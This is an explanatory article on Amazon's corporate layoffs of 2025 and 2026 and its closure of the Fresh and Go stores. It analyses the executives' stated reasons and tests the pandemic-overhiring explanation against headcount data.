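# Amazon's corporate restructuring of 2025 and 2026: the layoffs and the closure of the Fresh and Go stores

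## What Amazon cut and closed

On 28 October 2025, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, which are office jobs rather than jobs in its warehouses, delivery network or shops. On 27 January 2026, it said it would close all its Amazon Fresh supermarkets and Amazon Go convenience stores, and the next day it announced about 16,000 more corporate job cuts. Smaller cuts followed through 2026, the most recent on 1 December.

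Nickelsburg (2026) reported in *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* that Amazon attributed the layoffs to too much bureaucracy after overhiring during the pandemic. Outside experts instead suspected that Amazon wanted the money for AI data centres, and some employees said managers expected them to use AI tools to make up for lost colleagues.

### How Amazon is made up

Amazon's shopping website, the best-known part of the company, belongs to a division called Stores, which also looks after customer service and the independent merchants who sell through the site. Despite the division's name, when Amazon cuts corporate jobs in Stores, most of the people who lose them support the website rather than work in a shop.

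Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, rents computing power and data storage to other organisations. In the first quarter of 2025 it had sales of $29.3 billion and operating income of $11.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon's AWS cloud computing unit cuts at least hundreds of jobs* (2025). Other units make devices such as the Kindle e-reader, sell advertising and run the Prime Video streaming service. Amazon also owns Whole Foods, a chain of about 550 supermarkets that it bought in 2017 and is keeping open.

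About 1.57 million people work for Amazon, most of them in warehouses. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, put the corporate workforce at around 350,000 in early 2023, the last time Amazon gave a public figure. That workforce includes software engineers, product managers, recruiters and lawyers. Amazon had roughly 65,000 corporate employees in Washington state, where it has its headquarters, before the cuts of 2025.

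Together, the two big rounds equal between 8 and 9 percent of Amazon's 350,000 corporate employees, or less than 2 percent of its total workforce. The first figure is more informative because the cuts fell on office staff, but the 350,000 count was almost three years old when the cuts began.

Andy Jassy replaced Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as chief executive in 2021. Beth Galetti, senior vice president of people experience and technology, heads human resources and wrote the memos that announced both large rounds of layoffs.

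### The cuts in order

Amazon was already cutting jobs before the much larger round of October 2025. That June it cut fewer than 100 jobs in its books division, including some at Kindle and the book-review site Goodreads, according to Reuters' *Amazon cuts more jobs, this time in books division* (2025). In July it cut at least hundreds of jobs at AWS, including some among the "specialists", who help customers develop product ideas and sell them existing services.

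| Date | What Amazon announced | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 October 2025 | The October round, across many units | About 14,000 corporate roles |
| December 2025 | Cuts in Seattle and Bellevue, separate from the October round | 84 jobs |
| 27 January 2026 | Closure of all Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go stores | 72 stores, 58 of them Fresh |
| 28 January 2026 | The January round, across many units | About 16,000 corporate roles |
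| 3 March 2026 | Cuts in the robotics unit | At least 100 jobs |
| May 2026 | Cuts in Selling Partner Services, part of Stores | A "small number" |
| July 2026 | Cuts in the AGI organisation, which builds AI models | Undisclosed |
| 7 October 2026 | Cuts mainly in Stores | Fewer than 1,000 jobs |
| 1 December 2026 | Cuts in books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources | Fewer than 1,000 jobs |

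Amazon did not publish a breakdown of the October round by unit. Employees told Reuters that it affected devices, advertising, Prime Video, human resources and AWS (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Separately from that round, Amazon cut 84 jobs in December. Sutich, in *Amazon lays off more Seattle, Bellevue employees amid corporate restructuring*, counted 70 in Seattle, eight in Bellevue and six held by remote workers, and quoted a spokesman who attributed the cuts to "individual business decisions".

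Fortune (2026) gives the figure of 58 Fresh stores and dates the chain's launch to 2020. The total of 72 for both chains comes from a weaker source, *Amazon Announced Another Round Of Massive Layoffs*, an article on the personal finance site Money Digest. If both figures are right, Amazon had 14 Go stores left to close.

Galetti presented the January round as completing the October one. In her memo, published on 28 January, she wrote that many teams had finished reorganising in October but others "did not complete that work until now". She also addressed the worry that Amazon would now announce broad cuts every few months, writing "That's not our plan", but added that every team would keep making adjustments.

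Amazon has not announced a round of comparable size since, but it has continued to make smaller cuts. *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit* (Bensinger, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said Amazon cut at least 100 white-collar jobs in the unit, which designs the machines that automate its warehouses. In May, Amazon cut jobs on the team that helps outside merchants join the marketplace, arrange their logistics and manage their accounts. *Amazon cuts jobs in Selling Partner Services division* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the company did not give an exact number.

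The July cuts affected staff in Amazon's artificial general intelligence (AGI) organisation, which builds large AI models. The people who reported losing their jobs included some who adapted models for particular uses and some who worked in post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training, according to eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing*. Amazon said it was concentrating on the projects that mattered most to customers. Quartz (2026) also reported that the company would not say how many people it had let go.

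Amazon cut jobs on 7 October 2026, during Prime Big Deal Days, one of its largest sales events. A person familiar with the matter put the number at fewer than 1,000 white-collar workers, according to Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026). Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* that customer service, merchant support and retail engineering all lost staff. The affected employees worked in the United States, India and the United Kingdom.

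EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) gives two compatible estimates for the 1 December job cuts, fewer than 1,000 from Reuters and a few hundred from GeekWire. Amazon has not confirmed either. Its spokesman would say only that the cuts involved a "relatively small number of roles", according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026).

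Nobody outside the company can add up the smaller cuts of 2026, because there are no public figures for the May and July cuts. The October and December cuts together come to fewer than 2,000 jobs, and the robotics cuts add at least 100. On the figures available, the later cuts are small compared with the earlier 30,000.

### What happens when Amazon cuts a role

Amazon employees usually stay on the payroll for a time after their roles are cut. In the October memo, which Amazon posted on its website, Galetti offered most of them 90 days to look for another job inside the company, though the period varied with local law. Recruiters would give these internal candidates priority. Those who found nothing, or chose not to look, would receive severance pay, health insurance benefits and outplacement services (professional help with finding work elsewhere).

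The January terms were nearly the same. Galetti offered the 90 days to "most US-based employees" and said the timing in other countries would depend on local requirements. She did not repeat the promise that recruiters would put internal candidates first. Neither memo included a severance amount.

Amazon has described similar terms for the smaller cuts. In May 2026 it offered a separation payment, transitional health benefits and help finding a job. In July it told US staff in the AGI organisation that they would also get 90 days of pay and benefits. GeekWire reported that people affected by the December cuts who did not move to another job at Amazon would get severance, outplacement services and health insurance, with terms depending on location.

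Employees do not necessarily work during the 90 days. Matt McClain, who joined Amazon in 2020 to help predict how many employees it would need, told Nickelsburg that he was one of the 14,000 informed in October that "there was no longer a need to show up for work".

Because of this interval, a cut can make the news when Amazon announces it and again about three months later, when the jobs end. The 84 jobs from the December 2025 cut ended in February 2026. The January round took effect in late April, when *Amazon layoffs hit four states this week*, a Newsweek article in the Miami Herald, described "another major round of layoffs". The article drew on WARN notices, which US law requires employers to give workers and state officials before large layoffs and closures. Most of the job losses it reported were from the January round and the store closures.

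A notice made public on 3 November 2026 listed about 95 Amazon job cuts in Washington state. A spokesperson told Bishop (2026, *Filing*) that these were part of the retail cuts already reported.

Two other Washington notices may overlap with cuts in the table, so neither has its own row. One covered 57 roles, including software engineers, senior managers and directors. People Matters reported that Amazon had told these employees in May and early June and that their jobs would end in August. The other notice, which Schlosser (2026) reported on 31 August in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*, covered 121 office and warehouse jobs. The largest group was 49 people in one Bellevue building, ranging from entry-level engineers to a vice president of legal.

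### Roles and people

Amazon's headline numbers are counts of roles cut, not of people who left. Fewer people leave if some of those affected find other jobs at Amazon within the 90 days. For example, if 1,600 people in the January round did so (an invented figure), Amazon would still have cut 16,000 roles, but only 14,400 people would have left. Galetti wrote her memos on the day of each announcement, before anyone could know how many people would transfer.

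Galetti wrote in the October memo that Amazon would be reducing in some areas and hiring in others, and that the result would be an "overall reduction in our corporate workforce of approximately 14,000 roles". Read literally, that is a net figure, which would also be correct if Amazon had eliminated 17,000 roles and created 3,000. News organisations generally took it to mean that 14,000 people were losing their jobs, and she may well have meant that. The January memo does not mention an overall reduction and states only that the reductions "will impact approximately 16,000 roles". The familiar total of 30,000 may therefore add a net number to a gross one, in which case more than 30,000 people lost the role they had.

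The two numbers also don't measure the change in Amazon's headcount. People resign and retire without any announcement, and Galetti said in both memos that Amazon would keep hiring in areas it considered important. The corporate workforce could have shrunk by more than 30,000 over the period, or by much less.

### Whether it was the largest layoff

Nickelsburg, reporting for the Seattle public radio station KUOW, described the two rounds together as the largest layoff in Amazon's history. GeekWire and The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon cuts 16,000 jobs in historic wave of layoffs* described them in almost the same way. The previous largest was the elimination of 27,000 positions between late 2022 and early 2023.

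Amazon's layoffs of 14,000 people in October and 16,000 in January are its largest only if they are counted together. Their total of 30,000 exceeds the 27,000 of the earlier layoffs, which Fortune (2025) reported as rounds of 18,000 and 9,000. Neither of the newer rounds is larger than the earlier round of 18,000.

The two rounds can reasonably be counted together. Galetti described the second as completing work that began in October, and Reuters' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI* (2026) also described it as the end of a plan for around 30,000 cuts. The comparison with the figure of 27,000 is fair because that figure also combines separate announcements. The total for the two rounds is only about 11 percent higher, but rounding in the announced figures cannot explain the difference.

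The store closures make it harder to tell who is included in the 30,000. Galetti's January memo, sent a day after the closures were announced, referred to 16,000 "roles across Amazon" and did not use the word "corporate", so a reader could have thought that store workers were among them. Amazon officials told The Spokesman-Review that no store workers were included and that all the January layoffs were of corporate employees. Fortune reported that some of the 16,000 corporate layoffs were related to the Go and Fresh closures.

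The two statements are consistent if the jobs in question belonged to office staff who supported the shops, which is the natural reading of Fortune's sentence. The job losses among store workers would then be additional. Newsweek found in state notices that 691 workers were losing their jobs at five Fresh stores in Northern Virginia and about 742 at five more in Maryland. That is more than 1,400 people, none of whom counts towards the 30,000 under Amazon's definition.

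## The reasons Amazon gave

More than a year before the October round, Jassy told employees that Amazon had too many managers. He and Galetti repeated that explanation in memos, investor calls and shareholder letters. Their statements about AI were less consistent. Jassy predicted in June 2025 that it would shrink the corporate workforce, and Galetti mentioned it in her October memo, but two days later Jassy said that AI had not really driven the cuts.

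### The 2024 target for managers

In a September 2024 memo to employees, Jassy wrote that years of fast growth had left Amazon with many more managers and more layers of management. He complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings", of a growing number of managers who felt they had to review each plan, and of employees who held back recommendations because they expected somebody else to decide. He wrote that most decisions are "two-way doors", Amazon's phrase for choices it can easily reverse, and that he wanted employees to make those quickly.

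He asked each member of Amazon's senior leadership team to raise their organisation's ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15 percent by the end of March 2025. He also opened a "Bureaucracy Mailbox" for complaints about pointless rules and told office staff to return to on-site work five days a week from January 2025. He did not mention layoffs, and he mentioned generative AI only once, in a list of newer investments that were going well.

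An organisation could meet the target by dismissing managers, moving them into non-management jobs or hiring more individual contributors. Business Insider reported that, according to an internal document, the change could lead Amazon to eliminate some roles it identified as redundant.

Jassy later told Harvard Business Review that Amazon had beaten the target by the end of the first quarter of 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *Flatter teams, more risk* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported in April that he had said Amazon had passed the 15 percent mark. He did not give Harvard Business Review the ratio itself, so outsiders cannot tell how many managers Amazon removed or what happened to them.

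The October round came about seven months after that deadline. Galetti called it "a continuation of this work", but she set no new target in either memo, so Amazon gave no public figure for how many layers it wanted.

Neither of Galetti's memos mentions the pandemic or overhiring, though press accounts often give pandemic-era overhiring as Amazon's own reason for the layoffs. In 2024 Jassy wrote of hiring over "the last 6-8 years", a period that began well before the pandemic. The link to the pandemic is clearer in Business Insider's report of a 2024 companywide meeting, which said that the hiring spree had created "more layers" that "stretched" the company. In this account, fast hiring mattered because it added layers, which is a different claim from saying that Amazon had more people than it had work for. Having too many people would be a reason to cut jobs at every level.

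### How fewer layers could speed up decisions

In a hypothetical unit of 4,000 people, everyone except the head has one manager, so the number of managers is 3,999 divided by the number of people who report to each. The unit needs 800 managers if each has five reports and 500 if each has eight.

| Level | People, with five reports per manager | People, with eight reports per manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
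| 1 (the head) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 25 | 64 |
| 4 | 125 | 512 |
| 5 | 625 | 3,415 |
| 6 | 3,125 | None |
| 7 | 94 | None |
| Total people | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Of whom managers | 800 | 500 |

A real unit would probably give some managers a sixth direct report rather than add a seventh level for only 94 people, so the practical comparison is between six levels and five.

Suppose an employee on the lowest level of a unit proposes something that the head must approve. If the unit has six levels, the proposal passes through four managers before it reaches the head. If each of them, and the head, takes a week to review it, the employee waits five weeks. With five levels, the proposal passes through only three managers, and the wait falls to four weeks.

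Saving one week in five is a modest gain. Jassy's argument depends more on what he calls ownership, meaning that employees make reversible decisions themselves. An employee who needs only their own manager's approval waits one week in either unit, and one who needs no approval does not wait, so Amazon could give employees this ownership without removing any management layers.

Having more direct reports may still push managers to delegate, because they have less time to check each person's work. A manager who spent a 40-hour week entirely on the team would have eight hours per person for a team of five, and five hours per person for a team of eight. But people who need their manager's help or approval may wait longer for it.

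Jassy's 15 percent target would have changed this unit only modestly. With five reports per manager, it has 3,200 individual contributors and 800 managers, or four to one. Raising that ratio by 15 percent, to 4.6 to one, while keeping 4,000 people would leave about 714 managers, 86 fewer, and the unit would still have six levels. Moving to eight reports per manager would raise the ratio to seven to one, an increase of 75 percent.

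The unit has 4,000 people in either case. Flattening it reduces payroll only if Amazon dismisses the surplus managers instead of giving them other work. Flattening is also no direct reason to dismiss people who managed nobody. If removing management layers was the main reason for the 30,000 cuts, managers should make up an unusually large share of the people who lost their roles. Job titles in state layoff notices can help to check this.

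### AI in the June 2025 memo

On 17 June 2025, Jassy gave employees a different reason to expect a smaller company. Day and Soper (2025), in *Amazon's Jassy says AI will reduce company's corporate ranks*, reported that he expected the workforce to shrink over the next few years as Amazon used generative AI and agents to handle more tasks. Agents are AI programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf.

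He wrote, in a passage that EconoTimes quotes, that some of Amazon's existing jobs would require fewer employees, while other kinds of job would require more. This claim is about the amount of human work and would apply even to a company with no surplus managers.

Jassy sounded more cheerful on a call with investors on 31 July. He promised that AI would make employees' jobs "more enjoyable" and said it was already changing how Amazon did coding and finance (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to 'embrace' AI*). This did not necessarily contradict his June forecast, since work could become more enjoyable for the employees who stayed even if the workforce shrank.

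### The explanations of October 2025

In the memo Amazon published on 28 October, Galetti wrote that the company was "further reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources" towards its "biggest bets". She did not say what the bets were, or whether the resources were money, people or both.

She then gave AI as the reason Amazon was cutting jobs when it was doing well, calling it "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet". She argued that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be "organized more leanly" to keep moving quickly. She did not write that AI had taken over the work of anyone losing a job.

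She expected that in 2026 Amazon would keep hiring but also find "additional places we can remove layers" and "realize efficiency gains". She attributed this outlook to what Jassy had said earlier in the year. If she meant his June memo, she was presenting savings from AI as still to come.

Two days later, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked Jassy whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat. According to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Jassy replied that the announcement "was not really financially driven and it's not even really AI-driven", adding "not right now, at least". He said the reason was culture.

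Jassy used "culture" in much the same sense as in his 2024 memo on managers. He said that fast growth leaves a company with more people and more layers, which can weaken the ownership felt by those doing the actual work and slow everyone down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, took the word to mean "a mismatched cultural fit", as if the people losing their jobs had not suited Amazon, but the rest of Jassy's answer does not support that reading.

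He also ended his answer with a point close to Galetti's argument about AI, saying that the "technology transformation happening right now" made it important to be lean, flat and fast. He did not tell Mahaney whether AI would hold down Amazon's headcount in future.

### The explanations of 2026

Galetti did not mention AI in the published text of her January memo. She gave the reasons as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and came closest to AI with the phrase "a world that's changing faster than ever". The omission is weak evidence that Amazon's reasons had changed, because she was completing the October round and referred employees back to what she had told them then.

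In April, Amazon published Jassy's annual letter to shareholders, in which he wrote that operating like "the world's biggest startup" was "the primary reason we've worked to flatten our organization the last year". Amazon had highlighted the same ambition in his letter the year before. Jassy added that he was pleased with how much faster Amazon was making decisions, but he gave no measurement of this and did not mention the number of jobs cut.

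Elsewhere in the letter, Jassy gave an example of AI reducing the labour a project needs. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service through which customers use AI models, needed a new inference engine, the software that runs the models. He wrote that such a project might normally take 40 people about a year, but six engineers built it in 76 days with Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. That is about 1.25 person-years of work instead of 40.

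The 40 is Jassy's estimate, and Amazon did not test it by giving the same work to a larger team. He described the six engineers as very skilled. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it benefits from such stories. It had small teams before it had AI coding tools. According to HR Grapevine, Jassy told Harvard Business Review that EC2, the AWS service that rents out computing power, started with 11 people.

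The Bedrock example shows that by April 2026 Jassy believed AI could let a much smaller team do some kinds of engineering, which gave him a reason to employ fewer engineers. The example is not evidence that AI replaced anyone who lost a job in October or January.

Amazon gave vaguer reasons for the later, smaller cuts. After the December cuts, spokesman Brad Glasser told KIRO 7 that Amazon had adjusted some teams because "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities". He also said the company was always reviewing its team structures so it could move fast. He did not say what had been wrong with the old structure or which priorities he meant. EconoTimes noted that Amazon had not said AI directly caused the December cuts.

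### Whether the statements contradict one another

| Statement | Audience | Reason for having fewer people or managers | Role of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jassy's memo, September 2024 | Employees | Too many managers and layers | None |
| Jassy's memo, June 2025 | Employees | AI handling more tasks | The cause of a smaller workforce in the next few years |
| Galetti's memo, 28 October 2025 | Employees, then the public | Layers, bureaucracy and a shift of resources to the "biggest bets" | A reason for Amazon to be leaner and faster |
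| Jassy's earnings call, 30 October 2025 | Investors | Culture, meaning layers and lost ownership | Not really the driver, "not right now, at least" |
| Galetti's memo, 28 January 2026 | Employees, then the public | Layers, ownership and bureaucracy | Not mentioned |
| Jassy's letter, April 2026 | Shareholders | Operating like a startup | Not given as a reason for flattening, but credited with shrinking one engineering project |
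| Glasser's comments, December 2026 | Reporters | A structure better suited to Amazon's priorities | Not mentioned |

Jassy's June memo and his October remarks are consistent if taken literally. The memo made a forecast about the next few years, while his October denial applied only to one round of cuts and only to the present.

Galetti's October memo and Jassy's remarks are also compatible, although Galetti gave AI as a reason and Jassy played it down. For example, a manager's job might be to review other people's product plans. On Galetti's argument, Amazon should remove that job because the review slows the product down and AI has made speed more important. Nobody would then do the review, whereas if AI had replaced the manager, software would do it. Galetti did not claim that AI had replaced managers in this way, and such replacement is the most natural meaning of what Jassy denied.

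Amazon could also have cut jobs in October because it expected AI to do some of the work later. Jassy's June forecast would have given Amazon a reason to do so, and the words "not right now, at least" do not rule it out, but none of the statements confirms it. In that case, AI would be a cause of the layoffs even if no AI system could yet do the work of the people who left.

Jassy's denial of a financial motive is harder to reconcile with Galetti's memo, which two days earlier had named moving resources from some projects to others as one of the purposes of the cuts. That is a financial decision even at a rich company. Jassy may have meant only that Amazon was not short of money, which is plausible, since it had just reported $17.4 billion in quarterly operating income. No analyst on the call asked him to explain the difference. The memo is consistent with the theory that Amazon was freeing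 money for AI data centres, but Galetti did not say so.

### How far to trust the explanations

Jassy and Galetti know things about the decision that outsiders do not. Their statements are good evidence of what Amazon was telling people at the time, but much weaker evidence of how much each reason counted. Jassy had already complained about layers in the 2024 memo, so he did not invent that reason for the October round.

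Galetti's and Jassy's audiences gave them reasons to prefer some explanations over others. Galetti was writing partly for employees who would be staying, and "bureaucracy" is easier for them to hear about than software that might replace them. Investors may welcome news that AI is saving labour, particularly at a company that sells AI services, so Jassy had a commercial reason to credit AI on the October call. That makes his denial somewhat more believable. But he was speaking two days after Amazon announced the October round, when employees and the public would have reacted badly to a boast about replacing people with AI.

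Executives also risk legal trouble if they mislead investors about something important. That risk provides some protection against outright falsehoods, but phrases such as "not really" and "culture" are too vague to disprove easily.

The statements are also too general to explain individual job losses in units as different as Prime Video and human resources. A team that removed a layer of managers, one that dropped a weak product, and one that expected to need fewer programmers could all have said they were reducing bureaucracy.

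### Whether broad cuts became a habit

In January, Galetti assured employees that Amazon did not plan to make broad cuts every few months. The company then made smaller cuts five times in about ten months, so cuts did come every few months, but they may not have been broad. The October and December 2026 rounds were each less than a sixteenth of the size of the January round. The December cuts affected several parts of the company, but not many people in total.

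On the available figures, Galetti's statement has held up as she worded it, and her caveat about further adjustments covers what happened next. But employees who took her to mean that the job cuts were nearly over would have been wrong. In December, Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) described a restructuring that was still under way.

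In her October memo, she had warned employees more clearly that Amazon expected to find more layers to remove in 2026. The company announced the 16,000 further job cuts before the end of January.

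## Headcount records and the pandemic hiring explanation

Amazon doubled its workforce in 2020 and 2021, mostly by hiring warehouse and delivery workers. Journalists often describe the cuts of 2025 and 2026 as a correction of that hiring, but the cuts were to office jobs. Amazon does not regularly publish a count of its office staff, so outsiders can test this explanation only indirectly.

### Total headcount since 2019

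Amazon's published headcount includes full-time and part-time employees but not contractors or temporary staff. The counts below for 2019 to 2023 come from its annual reports, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from its fourth-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). The March 2026 count comes from its first-quarter results (Amazon, 2026), and the June count from its second-quarter results.

| Date | Employees | Change since the row above |
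| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2019 | 798,000 | |
| End of 2020 | 1,298,000 | +500,000 |
| End of 2021 | 1,608,000 | +310,000 |
| End of 2022 | 1,541,000 | −67,000 |
| End of 2023 | 1,525,000 | −16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 1,556,000 | +31,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,576,000 | +20,000 |
| 31 March 2026 | 1,575,000 | −1,000 |
| 30 June 2026 | 1,595,000 | +20,000 |

Amazon's workforce grew by 810,000 people in 2020 and 2021. Less than half of that growth could have been in offices, because Amazon had only about 350,000 corporate employees in early 2023. Even if it had hired all of them in those two years, the other 460,000 new employees would have worked elsewhere, and the real number must be much higher. Amazon was rapidly building warehouses at the time, and Jassy told shareholders in 2022 that it had doubled its fulfilment network in about two years.

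Amazon hired too many warehouse workers and corrected this quickly. In April 2022 Brian Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, told investors that the company had gone from understaffed to overstaffed as workers came back from sick leave. Headcount then fell from 1,622,000 at the end of March to 1,523,000 at the end of June, without a mass layoff. Warehouse workers leave often, so Amazon could shrink that workforce by not replacing everyone who left. This is the best documented case of pandemic overhiring at the company, and it had largely ended three years before the October 2025 layoffs.

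The recent corporate cuts barely show in Amazon's total headcount, partly because many of the people affected stayed on the payroll for months. Most people in the October round had 90 days to find another job at Amazon, so many were still employees at the end of December. Most of those in the January round were still employees at the end of March. By the end of June both groups had largely left, yet Amazon employed 17,000 more people than on 30 September 2025 (1,578,000). If all 30,000 people cut in the two rounds had left by then, Amazon must have added a net total of about 47,000 employees elsewhere.

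Many of those new employees probably worked in warehouses and delivery. Amazon reported that customers bought 17 percent more items in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Part of that increase, and perhaps part of the hiring, came from the timing of Prime Day, Amazon's big summer sale. The sale fell entirely in the third quarter in 2025 but moved into the second quarter in most large countries in 2026, according to the company's third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026).

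Seasonal hiring is even less useful as evidence about office jobs, because a company can need more people to pack boxes in December and fewer to write software or recruit staff. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that Amazon planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States, up from 250,000 the year before.

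### The size of the corporate workforce

The figure of 350,000 is old and approximate, but news organisations continued to use it as a current number. Daily Sabah's *Amazon earnings beat estimates on surging cloud growth*, for example, listed it alongside an up-to-date total of 1.56 million in its account of the October round.

Sources disagreed on the number even in early 2023. Reuters wrote that January that Amazon had roughly 300,000 corporate employees. The difference of 50,000 is larger than the October 2025 and January 2026 layoffs combined. It may come from different definitions of a corporate employee, which could include or exclude engineers who work in warehouses and the managers who run them.

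It is also unclear whether the 350,000 included people who were about to lose their jobs in the layoffs of early 2023. If it included all 27,000 people affected by the cuts of 2022 and 2023, and Amazon then hired only enough to replace ordinary departures, the corporate workforce would have been about 323,000 before the October round. If Amazon expanded its corporate staff again in 2024 and 2025, the number could have been closer to 400,000. The 400,000 is only an assumption, but it shows how much the percentages depend on the headcount used.

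| Assumed workforce | October round (14,000) | Both large rounds (30,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000 corporate employees | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| 323,000 corporate employees | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| 350,000 corporate employees | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| 400,000 corporate employees | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| 1,578,000 employees of all kinds | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Reuters described 30,000 cuts as nearly 10 percent of Amazon's 350,000 corporate employees, but the share is about 8.6 percent. On any plausible estimate of its corporate workforce, Amazon cut between one in 13 and one in ten of its office jobs.

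The smaller cuts change this only slightly. Free Press Journal's *How Many Employees Has Amazon Laid Off This Year?* (2026) put the cuts that had become public in 2026 at about 17,250, including about 250 in the devices and services unit. It called this total a minimum because Amazon does not publish a running count. Adding the 14,000 cuts from October 2025 brings the total to about 31,250, or 8.9 percent of 350,000, before the cuts of December 2026.

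Only a rough growth rate is available for corporate headcount before 2023. Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* quotes an India Today report that Amazon's corporate headcount tripled between 2017 and 2022. Neither article gives the underlying numbers. Amazon's total workforce grew about 2.7 times over the same years, from 566,000 to 1,541,000, so someone may have confused the two.

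If Amazon's corporate workforce tripled in five years to 350,000, it started at about 117,000 and grew by an average of about 25 percent a year. At a steady pace, it would have reached about 181,000 at the end of 2019 and 281,000 at the end of 2021. Amazon would then have added about 100,000 office staff in the two pandemic years, or roughly one in eight of its new employees.

If hiring continued at the same roughly steady pace, Amazon added another 133,000 office staff in 2018, 2019 and 2022, and less than half of the growth since 2017 came in 2020 and 2021. The steady pace is an assumption, and hiring may well have been concentrated in those two years.

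A federal form called the EEO-1 offers another way to estimate the office workforce. Large employers in the United States have used it to report their staff to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission by sex, race and job category. Adding together the senior managers, other managers and professionals gives a rough estimate of the US corporate workforce. That total may include warehouse shift managers, and it leaves out administrative assistants at headquarters, who belong to a different category.

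The EEO-1 form also leaves out employees in other countries, so it would not record layoffs at Amazon's large offices abroad. Outlook Business cited a report in The New Indian Express that the October round was likely to eliminate 800 to 1,000 corporate jobs in India.

Amazon's spending on stock-based pay is indirect evidence of its office headcount, because the company stopped granting shares to hourly warehouse workers in 2018. If the office workforce shrank a lot, this expense should eventually fall. Amazon reported that, compared with a year earlier, the expense was 9 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 percent lower in the second. It is hard to infer much about headcount from these figures, because the changes were in opposite directions and the expense also depends on the share price when Amazon makes each award and on how much of people's pay it gives in cash.

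### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Amazon paused corporate hiring in early November 2022. Later that month it began cutting jobs in its devices and books units and offered voluntary departures to some human resources staff. The New York Times had reported that the company planned to cut about 10,000 corporate and technology jobs, a number Amazon did not confirm at the time.

On 4 January 2023 Jassy announced that Amazon would eliminate just over 18,000 roles, most of them in Stores and the human resources organisation. He attributed the cuts to the uncertain economy and several years of rapid hiring.

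Amazon announced a further 9,000 job cuts on 20 March 2023, mostly in AWS, advertising, human resources and Twitch, its video streaming site. Jassy wrote that adding so many people in earlier years had made sense given how the businesses and the economy were doing, but that Amazon now wanted to be leaner. He said he had not announced all the cuts together because some teams had not finished their reviews in the autumn. In January 2026, Galetti gave nearly the same explanation for the three-month gap between the two large rounds of the 2025 and 2026 layoffs.

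The published totals differ because these announcements overlap. Jassy's 18,000 already included the people who had lost their jobs in November, so adding the reported 10,000 to the total of 27,000 would count them twice. Some articles date the layoffs to 2023, when Amazon made the two large announcements, and others to 2022, when the first dismissals took place.

Amazon cut several hundred more jobs in its Alexa voice assistant unit in November 2023, hundreds at Prime Video and its film studios in January 2024, and hundreds at AWS that April. The 27,000 total does not include these cuts.

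Amazon gave overhiring as a reason for layoffs most clearly in January 2023. Some press accounts that attribute the later 30,000 cuts to pandemic hiring may simply have reused that explanation.

### Whether overhiring could still explain cuts in 2026

If Amazon added 100,000 office employees in 2020 and 2021, as on the steady path above, the first 27,000 job cuts reversed only about a quarter of that growth, which supports the overhiring explanation. The later 30,000 cuts bring the total to 57,000, still well short of the number hired.

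Growth alone does not show that Amazon overhired. Pandemic overhiring could explain all 57,000 cuts only if Amazon had no lasting need for 57% of the office employees it added in those two years. If it had no lasting need for half of them, 23,000 surplus employees would have remained after the first layoffs, too few to account for the October and January rounds. The explanation would be more plausible if Amazon had added more office staff during the pandemic, or if the count included those it added in 2022.

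From 2021 to 2025, Amazon's net sales rose 53 percent before adjusting for inflation, from $469.8 billion to $716.9 billion, while its total headcount fell 2 percent. AWS sales more than doubled, from $62.2 billion to $128.7 billion. Many employees who were surplus in 2021 could therefore have had plenty to do by 2025. But sales growth would not have made work for everyone, such as recruiters hired to staff the 2021 expansion, who would have had less to do once hiring slowed.

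Ordinary departures are a bigger problem for the explanation. Suppose 10 percent of 350,000 office employees resign or retire each year, an invented but modest rate. That is 35,000 people, more than Amazon cut in the two large rounds together. At that rate, Amazon could have removed the surplus within a year by not replacing people who left, much as it did in its warehouses in 2022. For the surplus to last until 2025, Amazon must have kept filling jobs it did not need, or the departures must have come from teams that had no surplus.

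The second possibility is realistic. An AWS team that loses an engineer may have to hire a replacement, while a team with too many managers may lose none. Employees also have less reason to resign when other technology companies are cutting jobs. If managers hired or promoted in the boom kept their positions, the extra layers that Jassy complained about could have outlasted the 2023 layoffs even if Amazon no longer had too many people overall. This is the most plausible way that hiring in 2020 and 2021 could have caused cuts in 2025 and 2026, but it makes overhiring part of the explanation about management layers rather than a separate one.

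Some Amazon units may have been too large even though the company kept hiring, since a company can have too many recruiters and too few chip designers. But when a company cuts some jobs while filling others, the cuts are not necessarily evidence of overhiring. If Amazon hired a programmer in 2021 for a voice assistant project and cut the job in 2025 to hire somebody to work on AI chips, the original decision may have been sensible, and the cut would have resulted from a later change in priorities.

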